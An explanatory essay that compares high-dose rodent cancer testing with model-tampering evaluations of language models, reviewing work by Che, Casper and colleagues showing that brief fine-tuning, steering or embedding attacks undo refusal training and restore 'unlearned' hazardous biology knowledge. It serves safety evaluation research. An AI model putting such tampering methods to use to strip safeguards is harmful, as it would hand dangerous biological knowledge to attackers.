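# Extreme-stress tests as upper bounds on AI misuse: tampering attacks and the lessons of high-dose toxicology

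## Why toxicologists test extreme doses, and how language models are attacked

An extreme-stress test puts something under conditions much harsher than ordinary use to reveal harms that would otherwise appear too rarely to measure. Toxicologists give rats and mice far more of a chemical than people normally encounter, count the tumours and other injuries, and use the counts to estimate the risk at everyday exposures. Some evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) reason in a similar way about language models, the systems behind chatbots. They alter the inside of a model, measure how much dangerous help it then gives, and treat the result as an upper bound on what a user could get from the unaltered model by typing.

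### Dose, hazard and risk

The basic tool of toxicology is the dose-response curve, which plots the share of animals harmed, or the severity of the harm, against the dose. Most curves climb as the dose rises, but they differ at low doses. Some stay flat up to a threshold, below which the body clears the chemical or repairs the damage. For cancer-causing chemicals that damage DNA, regulators have usually assumed that there is no threshold and that even a tiny dose carries a small risk.

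A hazard is a harm that a substance can cause at some dose. A risk is the probability that it will cause that harm in particular people at the doses they receive. Table salt can kill in large amounts, which is a hazard, but the risk from a normal pinch is negligible. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) separates the two in its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005). Its assessors first ask whether a substance can cause cancer in humans, and under what circumstances, and then at what levels of exposure effects might occur. They also need an estimate of how much of it people take in. A high-dose experiment provides direct evidence of the hazard, but estimating the risk takes further steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

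### The two-year rodent study

The standard test for cancer-causing chemicals is a study of rats or mice that lasts most of their lives. *Test No. 451*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that publishes test methods for regulators, specifies at least three groups on different doses, plus a control group that gets none of the chemical. Each group contains at least 50 males and 50 females. Dosing is daily and normally lasts 24 months. One species therefore takes at least 400 animals. The US National Toxicology Program uses both rats and mice (Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2011, *Toxicity Testing in the 21st Century*), which doubles the number.

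Exposure usually starts when the animals are about six weeks old. According to Melnick, Thayer and Bucher (2007), in *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis*, the two years correspond roughly to the period from early adulthood through most of a human working life. Stopping at two years is a compromise, because old rodents develop many tumours even without the chemical, which would mask its effect, while a shorter study would miss tumours that appear late.

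Before the main study, researchers run trials of 4 to 13 weeks to estimate the maximum tolerated dose, which is the highest dose animals can take in a long study without marked weight loss or early death from toxicity. The conventional definition, in the OECD's *Guidance Document 116 on the Conduct and Design of Chronic Toxicity* (2012), allows toxic effects but no deaths, and weight gain at most 10% lower than in the controls. In the main study, the top group gets roughly this dose. Typically, a second group gets half of it and a third gets between a tenth and a quarter, partly as a backup in case the top dose proves too toxic and partly to trace the dose-response curve. Even the lowest group therefore often receives far more than people do. Manservisi, Babot Marquillas and colleagues (2016), in *An Integrated Experimental Design for the Assessment of Multiple Toxicological End Points*,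 mention some workplaces and high-dose drug treatments as exceptions.

Researchers also use long studies to look for a dose that seems safe. The "no observed adverse effect level" is the highest tested dose at which they find no statistically significant harm compared with the controls. Smaller studies are less likely to detect a real effect, so they tend to produce a higher, more reassuring level. The OECD guidance lists this among the measure's limitations and describes an alternative, the benchmark dose. Analysts fit a curve to all the dose groups, find the dose that raises the incidence of harm by a chosen amount (often 5% or 10%), and take the lower confidence limit on that dose. This method appropriately gives a lower, more cautious figure when a study is small and noisy.

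### What 50 animals can detect

Suppose a dose causes a certain tumour in 1 animal in 1,000, and undosed animals never get it. A study that gives this dose to 50 animals has a 0.999^50, or about 95%, chance of finding no such tumours. Yet the same rate among ten million people would mean 10,000 tumours.

The calculation also runs backwards. If 50 animals show no tumours, how high could the true rate still be? The usual method looks for the largest rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of seeing none:

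(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.058.

Zero tumours in 50 animals is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 5.8%. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after *n* trials without an event at roughly 3/*n*, here 6%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appear in a clinical trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule and warns readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked, because the rule holds only if they would have noticed any event that occurred.

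By the same rule, a group would need about 3,000 animals to have a 95% chance of showing at least one tumour if the tumour rate is 1 in 1,000. If the rate is 1 in a million, it would need about three million.

Even this is too generous, because a single tumour proves little. Researchers have to show that the difference between the dosed group and the controls is unlikely to be due to chance. In the easiest case, none of the 50 controls has a tumour. If the chemical did nothing and four of the 100 animals developed tumours, all four would be in the dosed group about 5.9% of the time, just missing the conventional 5% cut-off for a one-sided test. With five tumours, the figure is 2.8%. The dosed group therefore needs at least five tumours in 50 animals, a rate of 10%, for the difference to be significant. If a dose's true tumour rate were exactly 10%, the group would have five or more tumours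 only about 57% of the time. Tumours among the controls make an effect even harder to detect. In one rat study that Melnick and colleagues discuss, 64% of the control males had testicular tumours.

A study can detect rarer effects by using more animals or a higher dose. The OECD guidance describes the group size of 50 as a trade-off between statistical power and economic practicality, and acknowledges that the power is low. Manservisi and colleagues, who favour larger studies, write that 100 or more animals per sex and group might be necessary to identify the effects of low doses or weak carcinogens. Melnick and colleagues say a study using only low doses would need several hundred to thousands of animals per group. Raising the dose costs much less. If tumours increase in proportion to dose, a hundredfold increase turns a rate of 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 10, which a group of 50 has a fair chance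 of detecting.

The industrial chemical *p*-dichlorobenzene shows that a weak test can miss carcinogenic effects. Rats and mice that inhaled it at up to 500 parts per million, for 76 and 57 weeks respectively, showed no carcinogenic effect. When researchers later delivered doses of up to 300 or 600 milligrams per kilogram directly to the stomach for two years, male rats developed kidney tumours and mice of both sexes developed liver tumours. The later studies differed in length and route as well as dose, so dose alone may not explain the different results.

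High doses also make a negative result more informative. The US National Research Council, in *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), explains that toxicologists had come to define a "noncarcinogen" in practice as a substance that produces no significant increase in tumours at the maximum tolerated dose, in both sexes of two species. The definition does not apply if the top dose tested was well below the maximum, because a higher dose might have revealed an effect. Even a negative result at the maximum tolerated dose can mean either that the substance does not cause cancer in those animals or that it does so too weakly for the study to detect. Critics object that positive results can mislead, because the maximum tolerated dose can cause tumours through damage that never occurs at ordinary doses.

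### From animals to people

Suppose that a daily dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes tumours in an extra 10% of rats. To estimate the risk to people, an assessor has to extrapolate from rats to humans and then to lower doses.

For the first step, the EPA prefers data on how each species absorbs and processes the chemical. Without such data, by default it scales the total daily swallowed dose in proportion to body weight raised to the power 3/4. A 70-kilogram person weighs 200 times as much as a 350-gram rat, and 200^(3/4) is about 53. The person's equivalent total dose is therefore about 53 times the rat's, or about 2.7 milligrams per kilogram. Per unit of weight, the EPA thus treats people as nearly four times as sensitive as rats.

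The rule converts amounts, but it does not show whether a chemical that harms rats harms people at all. The National Research Council reported that about 39 known human carcinogens had by then been adequately tested in animals, and every one had caused cancer in at least one species, though often in a different organ. Nobody could measure how often chemicals harm rodents but not people, because so few substances are known *not* to cause cancer in humans.

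For the second step, the assessor starts from a "point of departure", a dose near the bottom of the range in which the experiment produced usable data. If the evidence suggests a straight-line relationship at low doses, or if nobody knows enough about how the chemical works, the EPA draws a straight line from that point to zero. In the example, the line runs from a 10% risk at 2.7 milligrams per kilogram to zero risk at zero dose. At a dose 100,000 times smaller, about 0.000027 milligrams per kilogram, the line gives a risk of one in a million, an estimate no experiment could check.

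When there is good reason to believe a substance has a threshold, assessors often divide the no observed adverse effect level by uncertainty factors that allow for differences between species and between people. With a factor of ten for each, a level of 50 milligrams per kilogram in rats becomes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram in people.

The straight line is a conservative estimate, meaning that its users expect it to err on the high side but have no guarantee that it does. The line overstates the risk if the true curve lies below it at low doses, and understates the risk if the curve lies above it. An upper bound is stronger, because the true value cannot exceed it, given stated assumptions. People in both toxicology and AI evaluation sometimes confuse the two.

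### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them) that represents the token. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which combines and transforms them to produce new vectors for the next. The model computes these intermediate numbers, called activations, afresh for each input. At the end, it assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

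The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, and a user's prompt doesn't change them. The prompt affects the activations only through the embeddings of real tokens.

Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it may pick up dangerous knowledge. They then try to limit what users can get out of it. In refusal training, they train the model further on examples or ratings that favour declining harmful requests. This mainly affects when the model answers, and much of the underlying knowledge can remain. Unlearning is more ambitious because it aims to remove a particular body of knowledge, such as methods for making dangerous pathogens, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether unlearning has worked, because a model that has lost the knowledge may answer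 ordinary questions the same way as one that merely fails to produce it.

### Kinds of attack, and who can use them

In an input-space attack, the attacker tries to obtain harmful output by choosing only the model's input, which is a sequence of tokens. The attacker may reword a request, set it inside a story, build up to it over a long conversation, or use a program to search through many possible prompts.

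A tampering attack changes the model's weights or its activations. The mildest attacks don't change the weights. In activation steering, the attacker adds a chosen vector *v* to the activations *h* at some point in the model, so that later layers receive *h* + *cv*. The coefficient *c* sets the strength and is this field's closest equivalent of a dose. An attacker can also replace the embeddings of a prompt with other vectors, which don't have to match any token in the model's vocabulary. This counts as tampering because nobody could type such an input, even though it enters the model where a prompt would.

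Other tampering attacks change the weights. Pruning removes some of them, usually by setting them to zero, and can damage the model's safeguards along with its other abilities. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model safer or better at a task, and an attacker can use it to weaken refusals or bring back knowledge that unlearning suppressed. Some developers also keep a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with requests that the released version refuses.

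Which of these attacks a person can mount depends on access.

| Who | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Steering, embedding changes, pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Yes | No | No |
| Customer with fine-tuning rights | Yes | Yes, through the provider's service | Normally no |
| Holder of open weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer, or a tester with the developer's full access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

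A hosted model runs on the provider's computers. Users send and receive text, and the provider can filter both and close accounts. Customers with fine-tuning rights can submit training examples and use the resulting model, but they never hold the weights, and the provider can screen what they submit. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, however, anyone with suitable hardware can download and alter them in private, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A tester who tampers with an open-weight model is therefore doing something that real attackers can also do. The comparison with high-dose toxicology fits best when the tester has more access than the people whose behaviour is in question, as when a developer tampers with a model that the public can reach only through prompts.

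Testers of a hosted model, like toxicologists, are limited by sample size. If 300 prompts all fail to draw out harmful help, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 1%, but only for prompts drawn at random from the same pool. That limit doesn't apply to real attackers, who keep what works, discard what fails and share their discoveries, and who may need only one success. Testing more prompts helps, much as testing more rats does. Tampering is the equivalent of raising the dose, and a comparison of attacks on 65 models used both tampering and prompts.

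A tester can alter a model's weights or activations and measure the harm that results. Is that measurement an upper bound on the harm people could get from the unaltered model using only prompts? If it is an upper bound only under certain conditions, what are they, and do real tests meet them?

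## The argument that tampering sets an upper bound

The argument starts from the fact that prompt tests can miss a model's worst behaviour. A tester who tries thousands of prompts sees only the worst that those prompts produced. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore treat any such result as a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour. Testers can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens, compared with roughly 10^80 particles in the observable universe.

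Tampering seems to offer a way around this. If a tester who can alter the model as well as prompt it can't get dangerous help, a user who can only type prompts should do no better. Che and colleagues asked whether evaluators could use tampering to learn about prompt attacks nobody has thought of yet. Since they couldn't test unknown attacks, they used five known ones as stand-ins. On 64 of 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks.

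Casper (2025), who co-wrote the paper, took the argument further in a talk that April, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*. Casper observed that, in the research so far, fine-tuning easily overcame the defences of leading models, and even the best defences withstood only dozens of training examples. Fine-tuning also drew out models' harmful capabilities at least as well as any other known method. This was true even for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger. Fine-tuning can expose such a behaviour without the trigger, which someone searching through prompts would have to find by chance.

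Casper concluded from this that resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples could be the basis of a safety case for models whose weights stay private. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Casper made a weaker claim for open-weight models, that such resistance could support a case that releasing the model is probably no worse than the alternatives already available. The difference makes sense because a determined attacker could fine-tune an open-weight model on far more than a few examples.

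### Bridges and chemicals

Che and colleagues took their principle from safety engineering, where engineers test critical systems under stresses at least as extreme as those they expect in use. Their example is a building designed to carry several times its intended load. They cite Clausen, Hansson and Nilsson (2006), who compare safety factors in engineering with those in toxicology, but their argument for tampering tests uses only the engineering half. *Generalizing the safety factor approach*, the 2006 paper, reports no sign that the two disciplines had communicated before.

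A safety factor is a margin engineers leave between the load they expect and the strength they rely on. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a common version. Engineers typically take a load that real loads exceed only 5% of the time, and a strength that real materials fall short of only 5% of the time. They multiply the load by one factor and divide the strength by another. With a load of 100 tonnes, a strength of 200 tonnes and factors of 1.5 and 1.2, the load becomes 150 tonnes and the strength about 167, so the design passes.

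Doorn and Hansson note in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* that engineers traditionally apply these margins to the calculated maximum load. An extreme load then differs from an ordinary one only in size, so a bridge that holds 80 tonnes has already held 40 while the testers were loading it. Surviving one stress is weaker evidence about a stress of a different kind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge could bear the weight of its traffic, but in 1940 a wind of about 40 miles per hour tore it apart.

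Tampering differs in kind from prompting because a tester who fine-tunes a model creates a new set of weights and doesn't search the possible prompts to the original model. Using the result to judge the original is like altering a bridge's steel, measuring how far the bridge then sags, and drawing conclusions about traffic on the unaltered bridge.

Toxicology lies between the two. The animals get the same chemical that people do, only more of it, but a large dose may do its damage in a different way. The EPA's 2005 guidelines (Federal Register, 2005) give the example of a substance that acts mainly by killing cells at high doses and by causing mutations at lower ones. Toxicologists have therefore had to defend extrapolating from extreme to ordinary conditions, which bridge engineers can often take for granted. This makes toxicology a harder and fairer test of the tampering argument than engineering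 is. If people can dispute the extrapolation from high to low doses of a single chemical, the extrapolation from altered weights to ordinary prompts needs at least as much defence.

### The argument in symbols

Harm can be measured in various ways, such as by the share of questions about dangerous biology that a model answers correctly. For any class of attacks, let M be the highest score that any attack in the class could produce, and let m be the highest score that the tester found. Leaving measurement error aside, m ≤ M, because the tester's attacks all belong to the class.

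If tampering covers prompting, meaning that the worst tampering attack is at least as harmful as the worst prompt, then

M(prompts) ≤ M(tampering).

Nobody knows M(tampering), however, so this doesn't give the evaluator a number. What the evaluator has is m(tampering), and the conclusion the evaluator wants is

M(prompts) ≤ m(tampering).

The measured result, m(tampering), is a lower bound on the harm that tampering could do. The evaluator cannot infer that it is also an upper bound on the harm that prompts could do, because M(prompts) and m(tampering) both lie at or below M(tampering), and nothing so far shows which of them is higher.

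Whether that works depends on two gaps. The search shortfall, M(tampering) − m(tampering), is how far the tester's strongest tampering attack fell short of the worst possible one. The extra reach, M(tampering) − M(prompts), is how far the worst tampering attack exceeds the worst prompting attack. The desired conclusion holds exactly when the search shortfall is no larger than the extra reach, so it can hold even if the tester misses the worst tampering attack.

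Suppose two testers examine the same model, one more skilfully than the other.

| | Skilled tester | Less skilled tester |
|---|---|---|
| M(tampering) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| m(tampering) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| M(prompts) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Search shortfall | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Extra reach | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Is m(tampering) an upper bound on prompts? | Yes | No |

The less skilled tester reports a ceiling of 0.40, although some prompt would score 0.55. Trying prompts as well would reveal the mistake only if the tester found one that scored above 0.40. If the best prompt found scores 0.35, tampering appears to have beaten prompting, just as it would for the skilled tester. Comparing the two kinds of attack can therefore refute an upper bound but can't establish one, because it compares one incomplete search with another. The same limit applies to Casper's observation that fine-tuning elicits capabilities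 at least as well as anything else. The observation is a good reason to prefer fine-tuning to other tests, but it covers only the methods people had already tried.

If tampering does not cover prompting, the extra reach is negative. Because the search shortfall can't be negative, the bound then fails however hard the tester searches.

### Five premises

An evaluator who can't measure either gap has to argue indirectly that the shortfall is the smaller one. Clausen and Cantwell point out that a safety-factor rule lets people draw logically valid conclusions from a test result, but those conclusions can be false if the rule is wrong. The same is true of the rule for tampering, which rests on five premises.

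Coverage is the premise that tampering could do at least as much harm as any prompt. Someone who controls the weights can also leave them unchanged and use any prompt, so the premise seems trivial in principle. A test can still fall short of it if the tester alters the weights and then asks only plain questions, because a clever prompt might cause harm that those questions don't reveal.

Adequate search is the premise that the tester's result fell short of the worst tampering attack by no more than the extra reach. Together with coverage, it is sufficient for the inequality to hold for the model under test. The next two premises are reasons to believe that the search was adequate and that its result carries over to prompts.

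One premise is that harmful output does not fall as the tampering gets stronger. Suppose harmful output peaks at a steering coefficient of 4, and at 8 the model produces only gibberish. A tester who tried only 8, assuming it was the harsher test, would report a misleadingly low figure. Testing the whole range would remove the need for this premise. Toxicologists make a similar assumption, that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause harm than a larger one. Clausen and Cantwell call this the monotonicity assumption and note that it is controversial.

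The other is a shared mechanism, meaning that tampering and prompting exploit the same or closely related weaknesses in the model. Without it, the inequality could still hold by chance, but an evaluator would have little reason to treat a tampering result as evidence about prompts that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanistic similarity between the two kinds of attack may be limited.

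Finally, the tested model must match the deployed system, because M(prompts) is meant to describe what people can get from the product they use. If that product can search the web or run code and the tested model could not, users may get help that tampering could not have revealed. Updating the product after the test can have the same effect.

### Two ways to use the result

Evaluators use this argument to conclude either that a model that resisted tampering will also resist prompts, or that prompts will yield no more than tampering did. Both conclusions rely on the same inequality, but they go wrong in different ways.

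Casper's proposed safety case is an argument from resistance. The evaluator tampers with the model, finds that harm stays low, and concludes that prompts would fail too. But the tampering may have failed because the attacker was not very good, or because it damaged the model so badly that the model could no longer answer anything. Suppose a model scored 0.70 on a multiple-choice test before unlearning and scores 0.28 after both unlearning and tampering, where guessing would give 0.25. The knowledge may be gone, or it may all still be there, in which case the search shortfall could be as large as 0.42.

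The argument from a ceiling doesn't depend on the safeguards holding. The evaluator deliberately breaks them, measures how much help the model then gives, and concludes that prompts would yield no more. In this argument, a successful attack is some evidence that the search was adequate. If tampering brings the same model back to 0.68, there is probably little left to recover. But the resulting ceiling is not very reassuring, because it means only that prompts won't get much beyond what the model knew before unlearning.

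So the inference tends to be most secure when it yields a high upper bound, which is the least reassuring result. The main exception is a model that never had much dangerous capability. If a helpful-only model complies with every request and still can't give a novice useful help with a dangerous task, refusals are not holding its score down. The model's answers may still understate what it could do, perhaps because the tester prompted it badly or because the extra training made it less competent. That concern is narrower than the one left by a failed attack, and a tester can reduce it by checking the model's performance on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

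### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose tampering yields a score of 0.60. People may take that number to support any of four claims, which need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that 0.60 is an upper bound, meaning that no prompt can score higher if the stated assumptions hold. A single prompt that scored 0.61 would refute this claim, or at least show that one of the assumptions was false.

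A weaker claim is that 0.60 is a conservative estimate, meaning that it probably errs on the high side. Che and colleagues claim this for fine-tuning, with the qualification that it holds "empirically". (Their list of contributions says fine-tuning can over-estimate a model's robustness. This must be a slip, since a conservative estimate overestimates vulnerability.) One exception among 65 models is compatible with a conservative estimate but not with a universal upper bound. The 65 models are not independent cases, because all of them derive from one original model and 64 are successive snapshots from training with eight unlearning methods, eight snapshots for each. The failure rate of about 1.5% in this sample could therefore be quite different for another model.

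Calling an estimate conservative doesn't make it conservative, either. In a hypothetical case from Clausen and Cantwell, toxicologists who apply a standard tenfold safety factor would call 0.4 milligrams per kilogram safe, although the same data are consistent with harm starting at about 0.15.

The third claim is that tampering scores predict prompt scores, meaning that models with high tampering scores tend to have high prompt scores. This can be true whichever score is higher. If three models score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under tampering and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 under the worst prompts, the tampering scores predict the prompt scores perfectly, but every prompt score exceeds the supposed upper bound. If every model instead scores 0.7 under tampering and anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 under the worst prompts, the bound always holds, but the tampering scores don't help predict which models will have higher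 prompt scores.

Tests using real attacks can also predict an attack's success without setting an upper bound on it. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for tests that need little computation but predict how well a large collection of attacks would do against a model. Directly asking for harmful content rarely worked as an attack. But direct requests and attacks on embeddings predicted the collection's success well, with a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94, using about a thousandth of the computation. Direct requests were therefore a useful predictor, but they succeeded too rarely to serve as an upper bound.

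The last claim is that the result proves a hazard exists, meaning that the model contains something dangerous that could come out. One successful attack is enough to show this, even if it isn't the worst one possible. The main complication is that fine-tuning can add knowledge as well as release it. If a tester fine-tunes a model on biology papers and it then answers biology questions, it may have learned some of the answers from the papers. If fine-tuning on unrelated text has the same effect, the knowledge was almost certainly there already. Even then, the result shows only a hazard in the toxicologist's sense, not that any prompt would bring the knowledge out.

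Casper moves between these claims in his talk. He first describes tampering as a "proxy" for vulnerability to unforeseen prompts, which is a claim about prediction, then as a source of conservative estimates, and then proposes the safety case. A safety case of this kind needs an upper bound, or at least a conservative estimate with a known and tolerable failure rate. A correlation, however strong, would not be enough, because a developer has to show that this particular model is safe, not just safer than most.

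### What regulators mean by an upper bound

US regulators have long described their estimates of low-dose cancer risk as upper bounds, and they mean something narrower than the phrase suggests. Under its 1986 guidelines, the EPA's default method was the linearized multistage procedure. It uses a model in which a cell becomes cancerous through a series of stages, and a chemical can speed up each transition. The lifetime probability of cancer at dose *d* is

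P(*d*) = 1 − exp[−(*q*₀ + *q*₁*d* + *q*₂*d*² + … + *q*ₖ*d*ᵏ)].

The term *q*₀ represents cancers that would occur anyway. Analysts choose the other *q* values to fit the tumour counts, and none of them may be negative, so in this model risk can never fall as the dose rises. At very low doses, *d*² and the higher powers become negligible, so the extra risk is close to the straight line *q*₁*d*.

In the procedure EPA (1992) describes, analysts first fit the curve, then calculate an upper bound on it that includes a suitable linear term. The slope of the line is the upper 95% confidence limit on *q*₁, written *q*₁* in EPA's *Comparison Of Cancer Slope Factors For Using Different Statistical Approaches*.

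An invented example shows how much this step can matter. Suppose the best fit to a rat study has *q*₁ = 0 and *q*₂ = 0.001, with doses in milligrams per kilogram per day. The extra risk is then about 9.5% at a dose of 10 and one in ten million at a dose of 0.01. But a curve with *q*₁ = 0.01 and *q*₂ = 0 gives the same risk at a dose of 10. At a dose of 5, it predicts an average of 2.4 extra tumours among 50 rats, compared with 1.2 for the best fit, a difference too small to detect reliably in a group that size. The confidence limit on *q*₁ must therefore be at least 0.01. The upper bound on risk at a dose of 0.01 is then at least one in 10,000, a thousand times the best-fit figure.

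The EPA called the result a "plausible upper limit" and warned in its guidelines that it was not necessarily a realistic prediction and that the true risk "may be as low as zero". Critics thought even this warning understated the problem. A magazine article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that cautious choices at many steps compound, so the final figure often exceeds the average exposed person's risk by orders of magnitude.

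The true risk can also be higher than the limit. If researchers repeated the study many times and the model were correct, about 5% of their 95% confidence limits would fall below the true risk. The limit accounts for chance but not for errors in the model. The procedure assumes that risk never falls as dose rises, and the EPA said that analysts sometimes couldn't use it at all when the observed tumour rates fell or levelled off at high doses. It also assumes that the way a chemical causes cancer at high doses is a sound guide to what it does at low ones, and that rats are an adequate stand-in for people.

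The 2005 guidelines replaced the multistage calculation with the straight line from a point of departure, but they still call that line's slope an upper-bound estimate. According to the Federal Register text, this estimate generally covers the average risk in a population, not the risk to highly susceptible people. The guidelines also list study features that tend to make the estimate too low, such as counting only some of the tumour types that appeared or using data from healthy adult workers. They add that assessors usually can't fully quantify their uncertainty about the model.

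The assumptions that the confidence limit does not cover closely resemble three premises of the tampering argument: the response does not fall as force rises, the mechanism is shared, and the test subject matches the population of interest. The limit does account for the effect of testing only a limited number of animals, and the tampering argument is weaker on this point. Testing fewer rats generally widens the confidence interval and raises the upper limit on risk, whereas trying fewer tampering attacks can only lower m(tampering) and the reported ceiling or leave them unchanged. In this respect a tampering result resembles the no observed adverse effect level more than a regulator's upper limit, because that level also tends to look more reassuring when the study is weaker.

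## What happened when tampering and prompting were compared

Most of the direct evidence for the tampering argument comes from Che and colleagues, who ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on the same 65 models and compared the scores. All 65 derive from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about eight billion weights that Meta released in 2024. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to it, each time using 1,600 passages of hazardous biology for the model to forget and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages for it to retain. They took eight snapshots from each run, which gave them 64 models, and another team had already released the 65th. Che and colleagues also tested the original model, which is not one of the 65.

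A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Guessing gives 0.25, and the original model scores 0.70. Good unlearning should bring the score down to about 0.25 without making the model worse at anything else, so the researchers rated each model with a formula that rewards the first and penalizes the second:

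unlearning score = (drop on WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25).

General ability is a weighted average of three other tests. Half the weight goes to a test with long written answers, because a model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test and still write nonsense. The best method, representation rerouting, lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability only from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its unlearning score is therefore (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45, or 0.96, where 1 is a perfect score.

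Two of the five prompt attacks searched for effective strings of tokens using the model's gradients, which show how its output would respond to small changes in the input. A third searched for strings to which the model assigned a high probability. Another language model wrote and revised the fourth, and the researchers wrote the fifth by hand. The tampering attacks changed the embeddings of part of the prompt, changed the activations at one layer, pruned some of the weights, or fine-tuned the model. One of the three kinds of fine-tuning, called "benign", used Wikipedia text, which has no particular connection with biology. The other two used biology papers, and one adjusted all the weights while the other adjusted only a small added set.

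Each prompt, embedding or activation attack had to be a single change that worked for every question. With a different attack for each question, a tester could push the model towards the right letter whether or not it had the relevant knowledge. The rule therefore makes a higher score much better evidence of knowledge. But it also holds the prompt scores down by excluding things a real user can do, such as tailoring a prompt to one question or building up to it over a conversation. The researchers dropped two kinds of prompt attack, translating the questions and filling the prompt with examples, after both consistently failed in early trials.

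### How far fine-tuning outdid prompts

The table gives the results for the snapshot with the highest unlearning score from each method.

| Method | How it tries to remove knowledge | Before attack | Best prompt | Best tampering | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | Sends activations on hazardous topics in unrelated directions | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
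| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | Trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PullBack & proJect (PB&J) | Filters activations to spoil hazardous answers | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection (RMU) | Disturbs activations on hazardous text | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | Makes activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
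| RMU with adversarial training | As RMU, but trained under attacks on its activations | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | Trains the model to do badly on hazardous text and well on other text | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

For representation rerouting, the best of the five prompts added 2 points and tampering added 40. A tester who had tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering returned ELM to the original model's level, even though ELM's unlearning score was almost as good as representation rerouting's.

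The damage took very little effort. A single update to the weights, computed from 64 passages of harmless biology, raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update on harmless text could hardly have taught the model that much, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. (The main text describes all the fine-tuning as taking at most 16 updates and 128 passages, but the appendix lists runs of up to 50 updates and 400 passages.)

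Large margins therefore account for most of the main result, that the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of 65 models. But Che and colleagues had chosen those prompt attacks themselves. To approximate an unforeseen attack more closely, they used a private one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

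One unfamiliar prompt attack outdid fine-tuning on five of 65 models, while the best of five familiar attacks did so on only one. Adding a second unfamiliar attack could raise that count but not lower it. For a conservative estimate, a failure rate of about 8% may be tolerable, depending on how large the failures are. If prompting typically beats fine-tuning by only one point in these cases, a small safety margin is enough, but a count of wins and losses doesn't measure the size of the gap.

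### Where prompts did better

For the original model, the best prompt scored 0.75 and the best tampering attack scored 0.71, the reverse of the usual order. A tester who reported 0.71 as the upper bound on what prompts could get from this model would have set it at least 0.04 too low.

Someone with control of the weights could have left them unchanged and used the same prompt, so the reversal doesn't show that prompts can do something tampering can't. The six tampering attacks didn't include that option, so the loss from trying too few attacks was larger than the gain from being able to change the weights. The four-point gap also isn't very large. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score near 0.73 would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, and picking the best of several attacks favours lucky scores for both tampering and prompting.

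The same reversal is likely in other models with no suppressed knowledge to restore. This model had not undergone unlearning, so fine-tuning could add only a point to its score of 0.70, while a well-chosen prompt may have helped it use its knowledge better.

The experiment on refusals fits this explanation. Che and colleagues took nine more versions of the same Llama model and measured how fully each complied with harmful requests before and after attack. Eight had been trained to refuse, and fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on all of them. A prompt attack beat fine-tuning only on the ninth, an "uncensored" model trained to comply with everything. Prompts again did better where there was no safeguard to break, but nine models are too few to establish much.

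This matters when evaluators use a helpful-only model to measure a ceiling, because such a model has no refusals to remove. Further tampering may add little, and the tester's skill at prompting may determine the result. Running the best available prompts on the helpful-only model and reporting the highest score would have avoided the mistake in both cases.

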